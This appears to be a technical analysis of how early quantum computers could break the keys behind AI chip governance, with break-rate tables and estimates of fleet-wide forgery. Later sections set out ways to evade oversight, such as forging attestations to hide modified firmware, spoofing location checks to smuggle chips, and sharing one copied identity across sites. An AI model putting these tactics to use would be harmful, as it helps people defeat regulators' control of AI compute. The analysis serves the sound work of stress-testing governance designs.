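# Which chip-governance keys an early quantum computer would attack first

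## What the keys in chip governance do, and how a quantum computer breaks them

AI chip governance is the attempt to control who uses advanced AI processors, and for what, partly through security features in the processors themselves. Those features depend on digital signatures. A digital signature is a short piece of data, computed from a message and a secret number called the private key, that lets anyone confirm who issued the message and that nobody has changed it since. A large and reliable enough quantum computer could work out the private keys used in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the signature schemes in common use.

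Researchers call a quantum computer that can break cryptographic keys a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. None is publicly known to exist. Google's Willow processor has 105 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, while Google estimates that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take about 500,000, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. An early CRQC would take minutes to break each key on some proposed designs and months on others, so its owner would have to choose which keys to attack.

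### The claims that signatures support

A regulator would want to verify that a chip is genuine, that it runs approved firmware, and that an authorized party has licensed it to operate. A governance key is any private key whose signatures support one of these claims.

Commercial products already check whether a chip is genuine and check its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes secure boot, a start-up check that lets those processors run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. These chips can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of a chip's identity and the firmware it is running. The verifier is the party or software that checks an attestation and decides whether to accept it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026)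 describes a cloud setting in which a remote party checks what a machine is running before trusting it. Intel (2026) offers a service that verifies NVIDIA's H100 and B200 in this way.

These features would have to withstand stronger attacks in governance than in the cloud. A cloud customer worries about a host who might snoop, whereas a regulator worries about the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 governance mechanisms and rates schemes that build on existing commercial hardware as near-term, but judges that attestation able to withstand a nation-state with physical access still needs research and development.

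Licenses are mainly a proposal. Ansari also puts hardware-enforced licensing in the research-and-development category. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a firmware update could deliver. The regulator signs each license, a small file that identifies one chip, grants it a number of clock cycles and carries a serial number so that the chip can reject reuse. A chip without a valid, unused license will not compute. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check into hardware, with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit halts some essential function unless it has recently received a signed license. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how to govern deployed AI agents, calls the license-signing key "the locus of governance authority." The US Chip Security Act would instead require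 checks on where chips are. It was still pending in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Signing, checking and certificate chains

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer runs it through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows how to find a different input with the same fingerprint. The signer then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

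A toy version of RSA shows the arithmetic. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose fingerprint is 4, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone with the public key raises 16 to the third power and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint, so the signature is good. An attacker who wants to sign a message of their own choosing needs the private key, which they can find by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 20, and the private key is the number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real RSA keys commonly replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which no ordinary computer can factor in a useful time. Elliptic-curve keys rely on a different problem,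 in which the private key is a secret number that connects two published points on a curve.

Manufacturers use certificates instead of having verifiers keep a list of every chip's public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The manufacturer's top key, the root key, signs certificates for a handful of intermediate keys. Each intermediate key signs certificates for many chips, and each chip signs attestations with its own device key. The verifier checks the intermediate key's certificate with the root public key, the chip's certificate with the public key in the intermediate key's certificate, and the attestation with the public key in the chip's certificate. If every check succeeds and only the rightful holders have the private keys, the attestation came from a chip that the manufacturer certified.

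Real chains can be longer. Gu, Valdez and colleagues intercepted the H100's attestation process and found five certificates in its chain (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). The chip's signed report contains 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a component such as firmware or configuration. The verifier compares these with the manufacturer's signed list of approved fingerprints, called reference values. A mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

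All of these checks start from a few public keys that the verifier or chip already holds. The verifier holds the root public key. Gu and colleagues observed that the H100's verifier discards the root certificate that arrives with the chain and uses a local copy instead, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root to match a false chain. The chip stores the public key that matches the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, or a fingerprint of that public key, where the chip's owner cannot rewrite it. Storing only the fingerprint saves space, but then the full public key has to arrive with the firmware. On the H100, the driver sends public keys to the chip alongside the signatures. A licensed chip would also need the license public key. Petrie's firmware proposal puts that key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration, while Petrie's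 embedded design wires it permanently into the circuit.

### What Shor's algorithm takes in and gives out

Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives quantum methods for factoring, the problem that underlies RSA, and for discrete logarithms, the kind of problem that underlies elliptic-curve keys. The number of steps these methods need grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so a longer key adds little safety.

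The factoring method works by finding a cycle. To factor 33, for example, one can start with 5 and repeatedly multiply by 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The sequence runs 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1 and then returns to 5, so the cycle has ten steps. The value halfway through is 23. Its neighbors are 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24, which shares the factor 3. (Some starting numbers don't yield the factors, in which case one tries another.) For a 600-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can find the cycle's length without stepping through it, and a laptop can then calculate the factors.

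The algorithm takes a public key and returns the private key. For somebody designing a governance mechanism, this matters more than how the algorithm works internally. The attacker needs no contact with the signer, no sample signatures and no chip.

This defeats the usual ways of guarding an important key. Organizations keep such keys in vaults, use them only in witnessed signing ceremonies, and store them in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. Petrie recommends these modules, along with strong physical access controls, against theft of the license-signing key. These measures help against theft, but an attacker with a CRQC doesn't need access to the stored key. Petrie lists quantum forgery of licenses as a separate risk with separate remedies, chiefly a mix of circuits that use different algorithms, some of them quantum-resistant.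 His main design stores only a public key on the chip, so probing the chip reveals no secret, but an attacker with a CRQC could use that public key to forge licenses.

A manufacturer can hide the public key only for a while. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that Shor's algorithm can derive a private key from a public key but not from the public key's hash. Many Bitcoin addresses show only a hash, which protects them until the owner first spends from the address and has to reveal the public key. Similarly, a chip that stores only a hash of the firmware public key conceals the key until the manufacturer ships the first release with the key attached. Anyone with a copy of that release can then read the key.

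The attacker needs the quantum computer only once per key. They then hold the same secret as the legitimate signer and can sign as many messages as they like on a cheap, ordinary computer. The forgeries pass the same mathematical check as genuine signatures. Cloudflare (2026), the internet infrastructure company, points out that whoever breaks a long-lived key keeps their access until somebody notices or revokes the key.

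### Why hash functions and symmetric keys survive

Hash functions have no private key to recover, and symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, have no public key from which an attacker could work out the secret one. Neither has any known structure that Shor's algorithm could exploit. An attacker would instead use Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that finds one right answer among *N* candidates in roughly √*N* steps.

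In theory that is a large saving, but the steps have to run one after another, and dividing the search among many machines wastes much of the gain. A hundred machines finish only ten times faster than one. Valsorda calculates in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that breaking AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel, each with 724 logical (error-corrected) qubits. He estimates that this would take about 4.3 × 10²³ times as much computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm. Babbush and colleagues likewise do not consider Grover's algorithm a concern for the hashing in Bitcoin mining in the next several decades.

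Designers can use quantum-resistant signature schemes that rely only on hash functions. Petrie also sketches license circuits that share a 256-bit AES key with the regulator, but this puts a secret back on the chip, where someone may try to extract it.

However, a secure hash function does not protect an RSA or elliptic-curve signature from a quantum computer. A forger can compute the malicious firmware's own fingerprint and sign it, without having to find malicious firmware whose fingerprint matches an approved one.

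### The model fleet

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 1,000,000 chips, each with its own device key. Ten intermediate keys each certify the device keys of 100,000 chips, and each of the remaining jobs has a single key. All of the keys are RSA or elliptic-curve keys. These numbers are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Governance key | Number | What it signs | Who checks the signature | Status |
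|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | 1,000,000 | One chip's attestations | Verifier | Deployed |
| Intermediate key | 10 | Certificates for 100,000 chips each | Verifier | Deployed |
| Root key | 1 | Certificates for the intermediate keys | Verifier | Deployed |
| Firmware-signing key | 1 | Firmware | Every chip, at start-up | Deployed |
| Reference-value key | 1 | The list of approved firmware fingerprints | Verifier | Deployed |
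| License-signing key | 1 | Licenses to operate | Every chip | Mainly proposed |

The fleet therefore depends on 1,000,014 private keys, all but 14 of which belong to individual chips. The running time of Shor's algorithm depends on a key's type and length, not on what it signs, so breaking the root key takes the same machine time as breaking a device key of the same type and length. A device key lets the attacker impersonate one chip, while the root key lets them create their own intermediate keys and use those to issue certificates for any number of chips that don't exist.

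Cloudflare expects the owners of early quantum computers, which will be scarce, to target long-lived, high-value internet keys, such as those behind root certificates and code signing. That is a reasonable first guess for chips too, but it leaves several candidates in the table, and their usefulness depends on what the attacker wants. A smuggler who wants to run unlicensed chips has little use for a forged attestation if nobody asks for one, while a company that wants to hide modified firmware from an inspector may need one. If each key takes machine time to break, the attacker has to choose which to break first.

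## Estimating how many keys an early machine could break per day

An early CRQC might recover 80 keys a day or take more than a month to recover one, depending on the machine and the kind of key. "A few keys per day" is a fair guess only for some combinations, such as a fast machine attacking long elliptic-curve keys.

The break rate is the number of private keys that one quantum computer recovers per day, for a stated type of key. It depends on three quantities:

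break rate = (hours of operation per day × chance that a run succeeds) ÷ hours per run

Most of the research concerns the length of a run.

### How long a run takes

Physical qubits make errors far too often for a computation of this length, so designers combine many of them into each logical qubit and correct errors continually. The Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1, is usually the operation that takes the most resources on such a machine. Shor's algorithm needs tens of millions of these gates for its arithmetic. If the machine performs them one after another, multiplying the number of gates by the time each takes gives a fair estimate of the total running time.

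*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presents an open design for attacking a 256-bit curve and breaks down its gate count. The algorithm works through two 256-bit numbers, 512 bits in all, and adds a precomputed point on the curve for every 16 bits, which makes 32 additions. A table lookup replaces the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer makes up for leaving out the last three, so 28 remain. On secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, each addition takes about 2 million Toffoli gates in the faster version of the circuit, for a total of about 58 million.

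Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, had reached similar numbers in March 2026. They kept their circuits secret but published a cryptographic proof that they have them. One circuit uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. The machine would have fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, each with about one error per thousand operations. The team assumes 15 microseconds per gate, of which 10 are for the control electronics to react to a measurement and 5 are overhead. The 90-million-gate circuit would then take about 23 minutes and the 70-million-gate circuit about 18. If the machine ran without a break and every run succeeded, it would recover 63 keys a day with the first circuit and 80 with the second.

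### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

Babbush and colleagues call superconducting, photonic and silicon machines fast-clock because their basic operations are quick. Their slow-clock group consists of neutral-atom machines, which hold atoms in place with lasers, and trapped-ion machines, which hold charged atoms in electric fields. Basic operations on slow-clock machines are about 100 to 1,000 times slower.

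The gap in break rates can be even wider. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with 11,961 atoms that would take about 264 days to break one 256-bit key. That averages about a quarter of a second for each of 90 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's 15 microseconds. The design is slow partly because its atoms take time to move and measure, and partly because it saves qubits by performing gates one at a time.

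Adding qubits can shorten the computation. Cain and colleagues project that a machine with about 26,000 atoms could perform up to 130 Toffoli gates at once and finish in 10 days. They call this estimate preliminary. It relies on measuring many groups of logical qubits in parallel, and earlier researchers had simulated only about ten such measurements at a time.

A slow-clock machine would need far more qubits to match Google's pace. Toffoli gates consume special quantum states that the machine has to prepare separately, and Google's nine-minute attack, explained below, would use about half a million of these states per second. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a fast-clock machine could prepare them at that rate using about 25,000 physical qubits. A machine whose error-correction rounds take 100 times longer would need 2.5 million physical qubits for this task alone.

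IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, has published the most detailed slow-clock estimate. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) divided the calculation for secp256k1 into about 75 million layers of measurements. At 29.5 milliseconds per layer, a machine with 19,397 ions would take 25.7 days per attempt, and they expect 63% of attempts to succeed. *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026) therefore gives an expected time of about 41 days per key. The expected time rises to about 63 days if the success rate is 41%, a lower figure for which the IonQ team has mathematically proved the algorithm's part.

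### The estimates side by side

Breaking RSA-2048, the usual benchmark for RSA, means factoring a 2,048-bit number. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million superconducting qubits could do this in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, but the computation would take about a week, as Cain and colleagues report. The Pinnacle design of Webster and colleagues (2026) would need only 98,000 qubits but take about a month.

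Each of these three designs uses a smaller machine than the last and takes longer to break a key. Improvements that allow the first CRQC to be built sooner may therefore also lower its break rate, at least against RSA. Gidney and Ekerå's machine could break three RSA-2048 keys a day, while the smaller 2025 machine would break one a week.

Cat qubits may avoid this trade-off. They are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of qubit error, so they need less error correction. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) estimates that 22,593 cat qubits could factor RSA-2048 in an average of 3.14 days, based on 9.6 runs of 7.84 hours each. With 610,530 cat qubits, the time would fall to 1.25 hours. About 30,000 could break a secp256k1 key in roughly an hour. The team regards this estimate as an upper bound because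 they reused operations designed for RSA.

The rates below are calculated from the published runtimes. The rates for IonQ and the cat-qubit designs allow for failed runs, and the others divide 24 hours by the runtime. None of them accounts for downtime.

| Estimate | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Key | Time per key | Keys per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | secp256k1 | 18 or 23 minutes | 80 or 63 |
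| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 29,588 | secp256k1 | 61.8 minutes | 23 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 610,530 | RSA-2048 | 1.25 hours | 19 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 22,593 | RSA-2048 | 3.14 days | 0.32 |
| Gidney (2025) | Superconducting | Under 1 million | RSA-2048 | About a week | 0.14 |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 256-bit curve | 10 days | 0.1 |
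| Webster and colleagues | Superconducting | 98,000 | RSA-2048 | About a month | 0.03 |
| Häner and colleagues | Trapped ions | 19,397 | secp256k1 | 41 days | 0.025 |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | RSA-2048 | 97 days | 0.01 |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 256-bit curve | 264 days | 0.004 |

For 256-bit curves, most of the estimates lie between about one key a month and 80 a day, though the smallest neutral-atom machine would be much slower. Rates above 80 a day are possible because the circuits keep improving. Häner and colleagues' circuit for secp256k1 needs only about 39 million Toffoli gates, with almost the same number of logical qubits as Google's faster circuit. On a machine with Google's gate speed, it would raise the rate from 80 to about 125 keys a day, after allowing for the 14% of runs in which the algorithm itself fails.

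RSA circuits are improving too. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) and *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), both from November, reduce the gate count for RSA-2048. The first brings it below a billion, compared with 2.7 billion in Gidney and Ekerå's design. At 15 microseconds per gate, a billion gates take a little over four hours, so a fast-clock machine large enough to run that circuit could break nearly six RSA-2048 keys a day.

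Someone checking whether a governance mechanism is safe should therefore use the fast end of the range, and treat the slow end as luck.

### Why nine minutes is a delay

Babbush and colleagues also say that their machine could break a key in about nine minutes. It would break about 160 a day only if it could keep up that rate around the clock.

The nine minutes start when the attacker learns the public key. The first half of Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves uses only the curve's base point, which is the same for everyone who uses that curve. The machine can therefore finish this half in advance and run only the second half once the public key appears. This matters for stealing Bitcoin, where the thief may have about ten minutes between the moment a payment reveals a public key and the moment the network records the payment.

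After delivering the key, however, the machine needs another nine minutes to prepare for the next one. Each key still takes 18 minutes of machine time, so the rate remains 80 a day.

Using several machines on one key shortens the attack but increases the total machine time. In a design that Babbush and colleagues cite, one prepared machine needs 208 point additions to finish an attack, while eleven prepared machines need 32 each. The eleven machines finish 6.5 times sooner, but together they perform 352 additions, which raises the machine time per key by about 70%.

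An attacker has no reason to use extra resources to break most governance keys quickly. The public half of a root key or firmware-signing key may be available for years before the attack, so machine time per key is the relevant measure.

### Breaking several keys together

An attacker with a list of keys on the same curve doesn't have to repeat the first half for each. Litinski (2023), in *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key*, pointed out that the second half leaves the prepared quantum state usable for another public key. With this state reuse, Google's machine could break nine keys by performing the first half once and the second half nine times, which would take 90 minutes, or 10 minutes per key. That would be 144 keys a day, and a very long series would approach 160 a day. Babbush and colleagues leave this saving out of their main estimates. State reuse requires the machine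 to preserve the same state through the whole series, whereas in separate runs an error spoils only one key.

Litinski's other saving is batched division. Division uses more gates than any other part of adding points on a curve, but several attacks that run in step can share one division. Suppose two attacks need 1/*a* and 1/*b* at the same moment. The machine can compute 1/(*ab*) once, then multiply it by *b* to get 1/*a* and by *a* to get 1/*b*. This saves gates because multiplication uses far fewer than division.

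Together these methods explain the "50 million Toffoli gates" in the full title of Litinski's paper. Breaking a single key with his circuit takes about 200 million Toffoli gates. State reuse reduces this to about 109 million per key. Running *k* attacks in step reduces it to 44 + 65/*k* million per key, or about 60 million with four attacks and 51 million with nine.

An early machine that can barely hold one attack could not run nine at once, because each attack needs its own 3,000 logical qubits of memory. Nine would need 27,000, nearly 19 times as many as Google's faster circuit uses for a single key.

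Whether batching is worthwhile on a larger machine depends on how its parts connect. Litinski describes a photonic machine with long-range connections between modules. With 6,000 modules, it produces one key every 9.7 minutes. With 24,000, it produces four keys together every 5.6 minutes, or one every 1.4 minutes on average, so quadrupling the machine gives almost seven times as many keys. Both speeds would require faster control electronics than Google assumes, or arithmetic that runs more steps in parallel. Without either, the smaller machine could take 36 minutes per key. If qubits can interact only with their neighbors, doubling their number reduces the gates per key by less than half, and the owner would do better to run two separate machines.

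These savings matter mainly to an attacker who wants many device keys on the same curve, and they do not help one who needs only the root key. They also do not apply to RSA, because each RSA key has its own modulus, so attacks on different keys share no arithmetic.

### Adjusting for longer keys

The estimates above are for secp256k1 and RSA-2048, but *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* notes that certificate roots and firmware keys mostly do not use secp256k1. They are more likely to use P-256 or P-384, 256-bit and 384-bit curves that the US government standardized, or RSA keys of 2,048 to 4,096 bits.

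The number of gates needed to break a key depends on the curve's prime as well as its length. The prime for secp256k1 is very close to a power of two, which simplifies the arithmetic. Schrottenloher also gives a circuit that works for any 256-bit prime, but it needs about 84 million Toffoli gates instead of 58 million for secp256k1, or 1.46 times as many. A circuit tailored to P-256 might need fewer, but 1.46 is a reasonable multiplier until somebody publishes one. The 10-day neutral-atom estimate probably needs the same adjustment, because Cain and colleagues name P-256 as the target but take their gate counts from Babbush and colleagues, whose proof covers secp256k1.

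The number of gates grows with the cube of the key length in bits, because the number of point additions grows in proportion to the length and the number of gates in each addition grows with the square of the length. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same cubic growth for a different circuit. A P-384 key is 1.5 times as long as a 256-bit key, so the extra length multiplies the number of gates by 1.5³, or 3.375. Multiplying by 1.46 for the prime gives about 4.9, so a P-384 key should take roughly five times as long to break as a secp256k1 key.

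The cubic rule also holds for the standard form of Shor's algorithm against RSA. RSA-3072 keys are 1.5 times as long as RSA-2048 keys, so they should take 3.375 times as long to factor. RSA-4096 keys are twice as long as RSA-2048 keys and should take eight times as long to factor.

All the results in this table are extrapolations from published estimates.

| Key | Multiplier | Starting estimate | Time per key | Keys per day |
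|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 1.46 | Google, 18 minutes | 26 minutes | 55 |
| P-256 | 1.46 | Cat qubits, 61.8 minutes | 1.5 hours | 16 |
| P-384 | 4.9 | Google, 18 minutes | 1.5 hours | 16 |
| P-384 | 4.9 | Cat qubits, 61.8 minutes | 5.1 hours | 4.7 |
| P-384 | 4.9 | IonQ, 41 days | 200 days | 0.005 |
| RSA-3072 | 3.375 | 610,530 cat qubits, 1.25 hours | 4.2 hours | 5.7 |
| RSA-3072 | 3.375 | 22,593 cat qubits, 3.14 days | 11 days | 0.09 |
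| RSA-4096 | 8 | 610,530 cat qubits, 1.25 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 |
| RSA-4096 | 8 | 22,593 cat qubits, 3.14 days | 25 days | 0.04 |

Longer keys would also require more qubits than the starting estimates assume. Luo and colleagues' circuit needs 1,333 logical qubits for a 256-bit curve and 1,973 for a 384-bit one. For RSA, *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that Gidney's 2025 method needs about 1,400 logical qubits for a 2,048-bit key and 2,043 for a 3,072-bit key. The number of physical qubits would grow faster than the number of logical qubits, because a longer run on more logical qubits has more chances to fail, so each logical qubit needs stronger protection against errors.

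The rule is least reliable for machines that perform many gates at once. Cain and colleagues' faster designs use adders whose number of successive steps grows much more slowly than the key length, so the time should grow more slowly than the cube of the key length if the machine has enough extra qubits. The table therefore leaves these designs out.

A longer key therefore slows an attacker by a modest factor. It might also be out of reach of the first machine, if that machine is just large enough to break a 256-bit curve. But the owner of such a machine has a strong reason to build one with 50% more qubits.

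### What could slow a first machine

The largest current machines have only about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), and nobody has demonstrated more than roughly a hundred logical qubits. IonQ says a machine the size of its design fits its roadmap for about 2028. All the runtimes above therefore depend on hardware assumptions that builders have tested only in part or on a small scale.

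**Error rates.** IonQ's design assumes one error per 10,000 two-qubit operations, a rate its researchers have achieved with only two ions. *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack* recalculates the result for 1.5 errors per 10,000 and finds that memory errors alone would ruin 89% of runs. The algorithm itself also sometimes fails, so fewer than one run in ten would succeed, and breaking a key would take about nine months. Häner and colleagues consider their calculation of memory errors conservative. Stronger error correction would help but would need more ions.

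If the more common kind of error became twice as frequent, the cat-qubit machine would take 3.63 days instead of 3.14 to factor RSA-2048 and would need about 3,000 more qubits. Errors that flip a qubit between 0 and 1 are a bigger concern for this estimate. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit goes about 100 years between such flips, and they acknowledge that even two months is far beyond what anyone has measured. They estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if flips came about once an hour.

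**Slower operations.** IonQ's estimate of 25.7 days assumes that a basic cycle takes 200 microseconds. If the cycle took twice as long, the estimate would rise to 51 days. Google's estimate of 18 minutes similarly assumes that the control electronics react in 10 microseconds. If they took 20, breaking a key would take 36 minutes and the rate would fall to 40 keys a day.

**Defective qubits and multiple chips.** The published counts include only working qubits. On a superconducting chip, some qubits will be defective from the start, and the builder will have to arrange the error correction around them, which requires extra qubits or weakens the protection. Half a million qubits may also not fit on one chip. *Taming Spacetime Overhead and Design Complexity in Distributed Fault-Tolerant Superconducting Quantum Computation* (2026) examines RSA-2048 factoring across several chips, where the links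 add errors and delays and take up additional qubits. Similarly, IonQ's design assumes a single continuous grid of ions, but the company said in 2025 that its 2028 system would consist of two connected chips.

An operator cannot save a half-finished quantum computation and resume it after a repair, so long runs are much more vulnerable to breakdowns than short ones. If a machine stopped unexpectedly once a week on average, at random times, an 18-minute run would finish 99.8% of the time, a 7.84-hour run about 95% of the time, and a 25.7-day run only about 2.5% of the time. Slow-clock machines would need to be far more dependable than fast-clock ones to reach the rates in the table.

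One remedy is to make each run shorter. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split the attack on a secp256k1 key into 102 runs that each recover a little information about the key. An ordinary computer then combines the results, even if about 9% of the runs go wrong. Each run uses 11.9 million Toffoli gates and 1,246 logical qubits, so the attack can tolerate almost four times as many errors per gate as Häner and colleagues' circuit allows. However, the runs together require far more work, about 1.2 billion gates per key. At Google's speed that takes five hours, and the rate falls to just under five keys a day. On IonQ's machine, if the time per gate stayed the same, the 102 runs would take more than two years.

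Ordinary early reliability problems could also limit a first machine to a few keys per day. Google's design has an extrapolated rate of 16 P-384 keys a day, but this drops to four if the machine is out of service half the time and half of its runs fail. The owner could expect the rate to rise as the machine became more reliable, and could multiply it by building more machines.

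## Checking whether chip-by-chip forgery could reach millions of chips

One early quantum computer could not recover every device key in a large fleet during the chips' working lives, but most attackers would not need every key. A smuggler needs only the keys of the smuggled chips, and with some verifiers an attacker could use a single key to impersonate thousands of chips.

The time an attack takes is:

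days = device keys needed ÷ (break rate × number of quantum computers)

### Breaking every device key

The model fleet has 1,000,000 device keys. One quantum computer would need about 34 years to break them all at 80 keys a day, the rate implied by the faster of the two circuits that Babbush and colleagues describe. It would need 114 years at 24 keys a day, which is close to the estimate for 30,000 cat qubits, and about 27,000 years at one key every ten days, the projection for 26,000 neutral atoms.

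Those rates are for secp256k1, which chips are unlikely to use. The table extends them to P-256 and P-384 using the earlier multipliers of 1.46 and 4.9. It also shows the effect of Litinski's fourfold saving from breaking several keys together.

| Rate against secp256k1 | secp256k1 | secp256k1, fourfold saving | P-256 | P-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 a day | 34 years | 8.6 years | 50 years | 170 years |
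| 24 a day | 114 years | 29 years | 167 years | 560 years |
| One every ten days | 27,000 years | 6,800 years | 40,000 years | More than 40,000 years |

The last entry is a lower bound, because the multiplier for longer keys is unreliable when a machine performs many gates at once. If the fourfold saving also worked for P-384, the other two entries in that column would fall to about 42 and 140 years.

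The saving may be smaller in practice, because it comes from Litinski's circuit and Google's may not gain as much. A batch of nine keys also needs 27,000 logical qubits. An attacker with that many could instead run 18 copies of Google's circuit in parallel and break the whole fleet's keys in under two years. State reuse, the part of the saving that needs no extra logical qubits, would at best halve the time, to 17 years.

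Adding machines would therefore do more than cleverer batching to make forgery practical at this scale. Several machines can divide the keys among themselves without wasting any work, so ten machines take a tenth of the time. Better circuits would also speed up the attack. With IonQ's recent circuit, Google's machine would break about 125 keys a day and need 22 years for the fleet, and ten such machines would need just over two years.

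The 34-year figure also assumes that the owner never improves the machine or builds another. If the owner's total capacity instead started at 80 keys a day and doubled every year, the owner would break the last key after just over five years.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of keys an attacker could break while the chips are still in use. If chips stay in service for five years, one machine breaking 80 keys a day could break 146,000 device keys, about 15% of the fleet, and seven machines could break them all. At one key every ten days, a machine would break about 180 keys in five years, so the attacker would need roughly 5,500 machines to cover the fleet. A million separate device keys are therefore good protection against slow machines or a single fast one, but not against a handful of fast ones.

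### How many keys an attacker needs

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 10,000 chips and wants to hide the chips' modified firmware from an inspector. (Getting that firmware past secure boot is a separate problem.) A chip that works as designed will report the modification, so the company needs each chip's private device key to sign a false report instead. It can read the public keys from its chips' certificates and start deriving the private keys immediately.

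Breaking 10,000 keys takes 125 days at 80 keys a day, about 14 months at 24 a day, and 274 years at one every ten days. Longer keys help only moderately against the fast machine, which would need about six months for 10,000 P-256 keys and 20 months for 10,000 P-384 keys. Whether chip-by-chip forgery is practical for a single cluster therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of quantum computer comes first.

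The company may not need all 10,000 keys, because any chip that still runs approved firmware can give the inspector an accurate answer. If only 500 of the chips run modified firmware, the company needs 500 keys, which would take about six days at 80 a day, or nearly 14 years at one every ten days.

Smuggling likewise takes one recovered key per chip, so smuggling 500 chips takes 500 keys. Suppose a regulator checks where a chip is by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply, since a reply from another continent would arrive too late. A smuggler who has recovered the device key can leave a cheap computer in the approved data center to sign the replies, and ship the chip abroad. Each chip's identity still appears in only one place, so a search for duplicates would find nothing.

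In both cases the attacker profits long before breaking the last key. At 80 keys a day, the attacker can send the first false report after 18 minutes, and the smuggler can ship 80 chips after the first day. A design that is safe only because breaking every key takes years has to tolerate whatever the attacker gains in the meantime.

An outsider attacking someone else's fleet must also obtain each chip's public key, which Shor's algorithm needs and the manufacturer need not publish. But chips send verifiers their certificates, which contain these keys, so anyone who runs or breaks into a widely used verification service could collect them in bulk.

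### One identity answering for many chips

A valid attestation shows that the signer holds a chip's private key, but not that the key is still inside the chip. Once an attacker has recovered a device key, ordinary software can sign with it on any number of servers, including servers that contain no approved chip. Verifiers typically send a fresh random number for the chip to include in its attestation. This prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation, but an attacker with a copied key can still sign each new number.

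If several machines can share one identity without anyone noticing, the number of keys in the formula is divided by the number of machines sharing each identity. Suppose a company wants to pass off 10,000 machines as approved ones, with 500 in each of 20 data centers. A different verifier checks each site, rejects duplicates within it, and never compares records with the others. The company can use the same 500 identities at every site, so at 80 keys a day it needs about six days instead of 125.

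If the verifiers do not check for duplicates, one key works for all 10,000 machines. Even the neutral-atom quantum computer could produce that key in ten days, so the difference between fast-clock and slow-clock quantum computers, which decided the single-cluster case, hardly matters here.

Detecting a copied chip identity depends on what the verifier records. Software that checks each attestation separately would accept the same identity 10,000 times. A cloud customer who checks one rented machine sees only one attestation, so they have nothing to compare it with. Checking against a list of enrolled chip keys wouldn't reveal the copying either, because the copied identity is on the list.

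To force the attacker back to one key per chip, a regulator would have to count distinct identities across every site and require the chips to answer within a short period. If they had longer, the attacker could use one copied key at each site in turn, because a chip that appeared in two cities in the same month might have moved.

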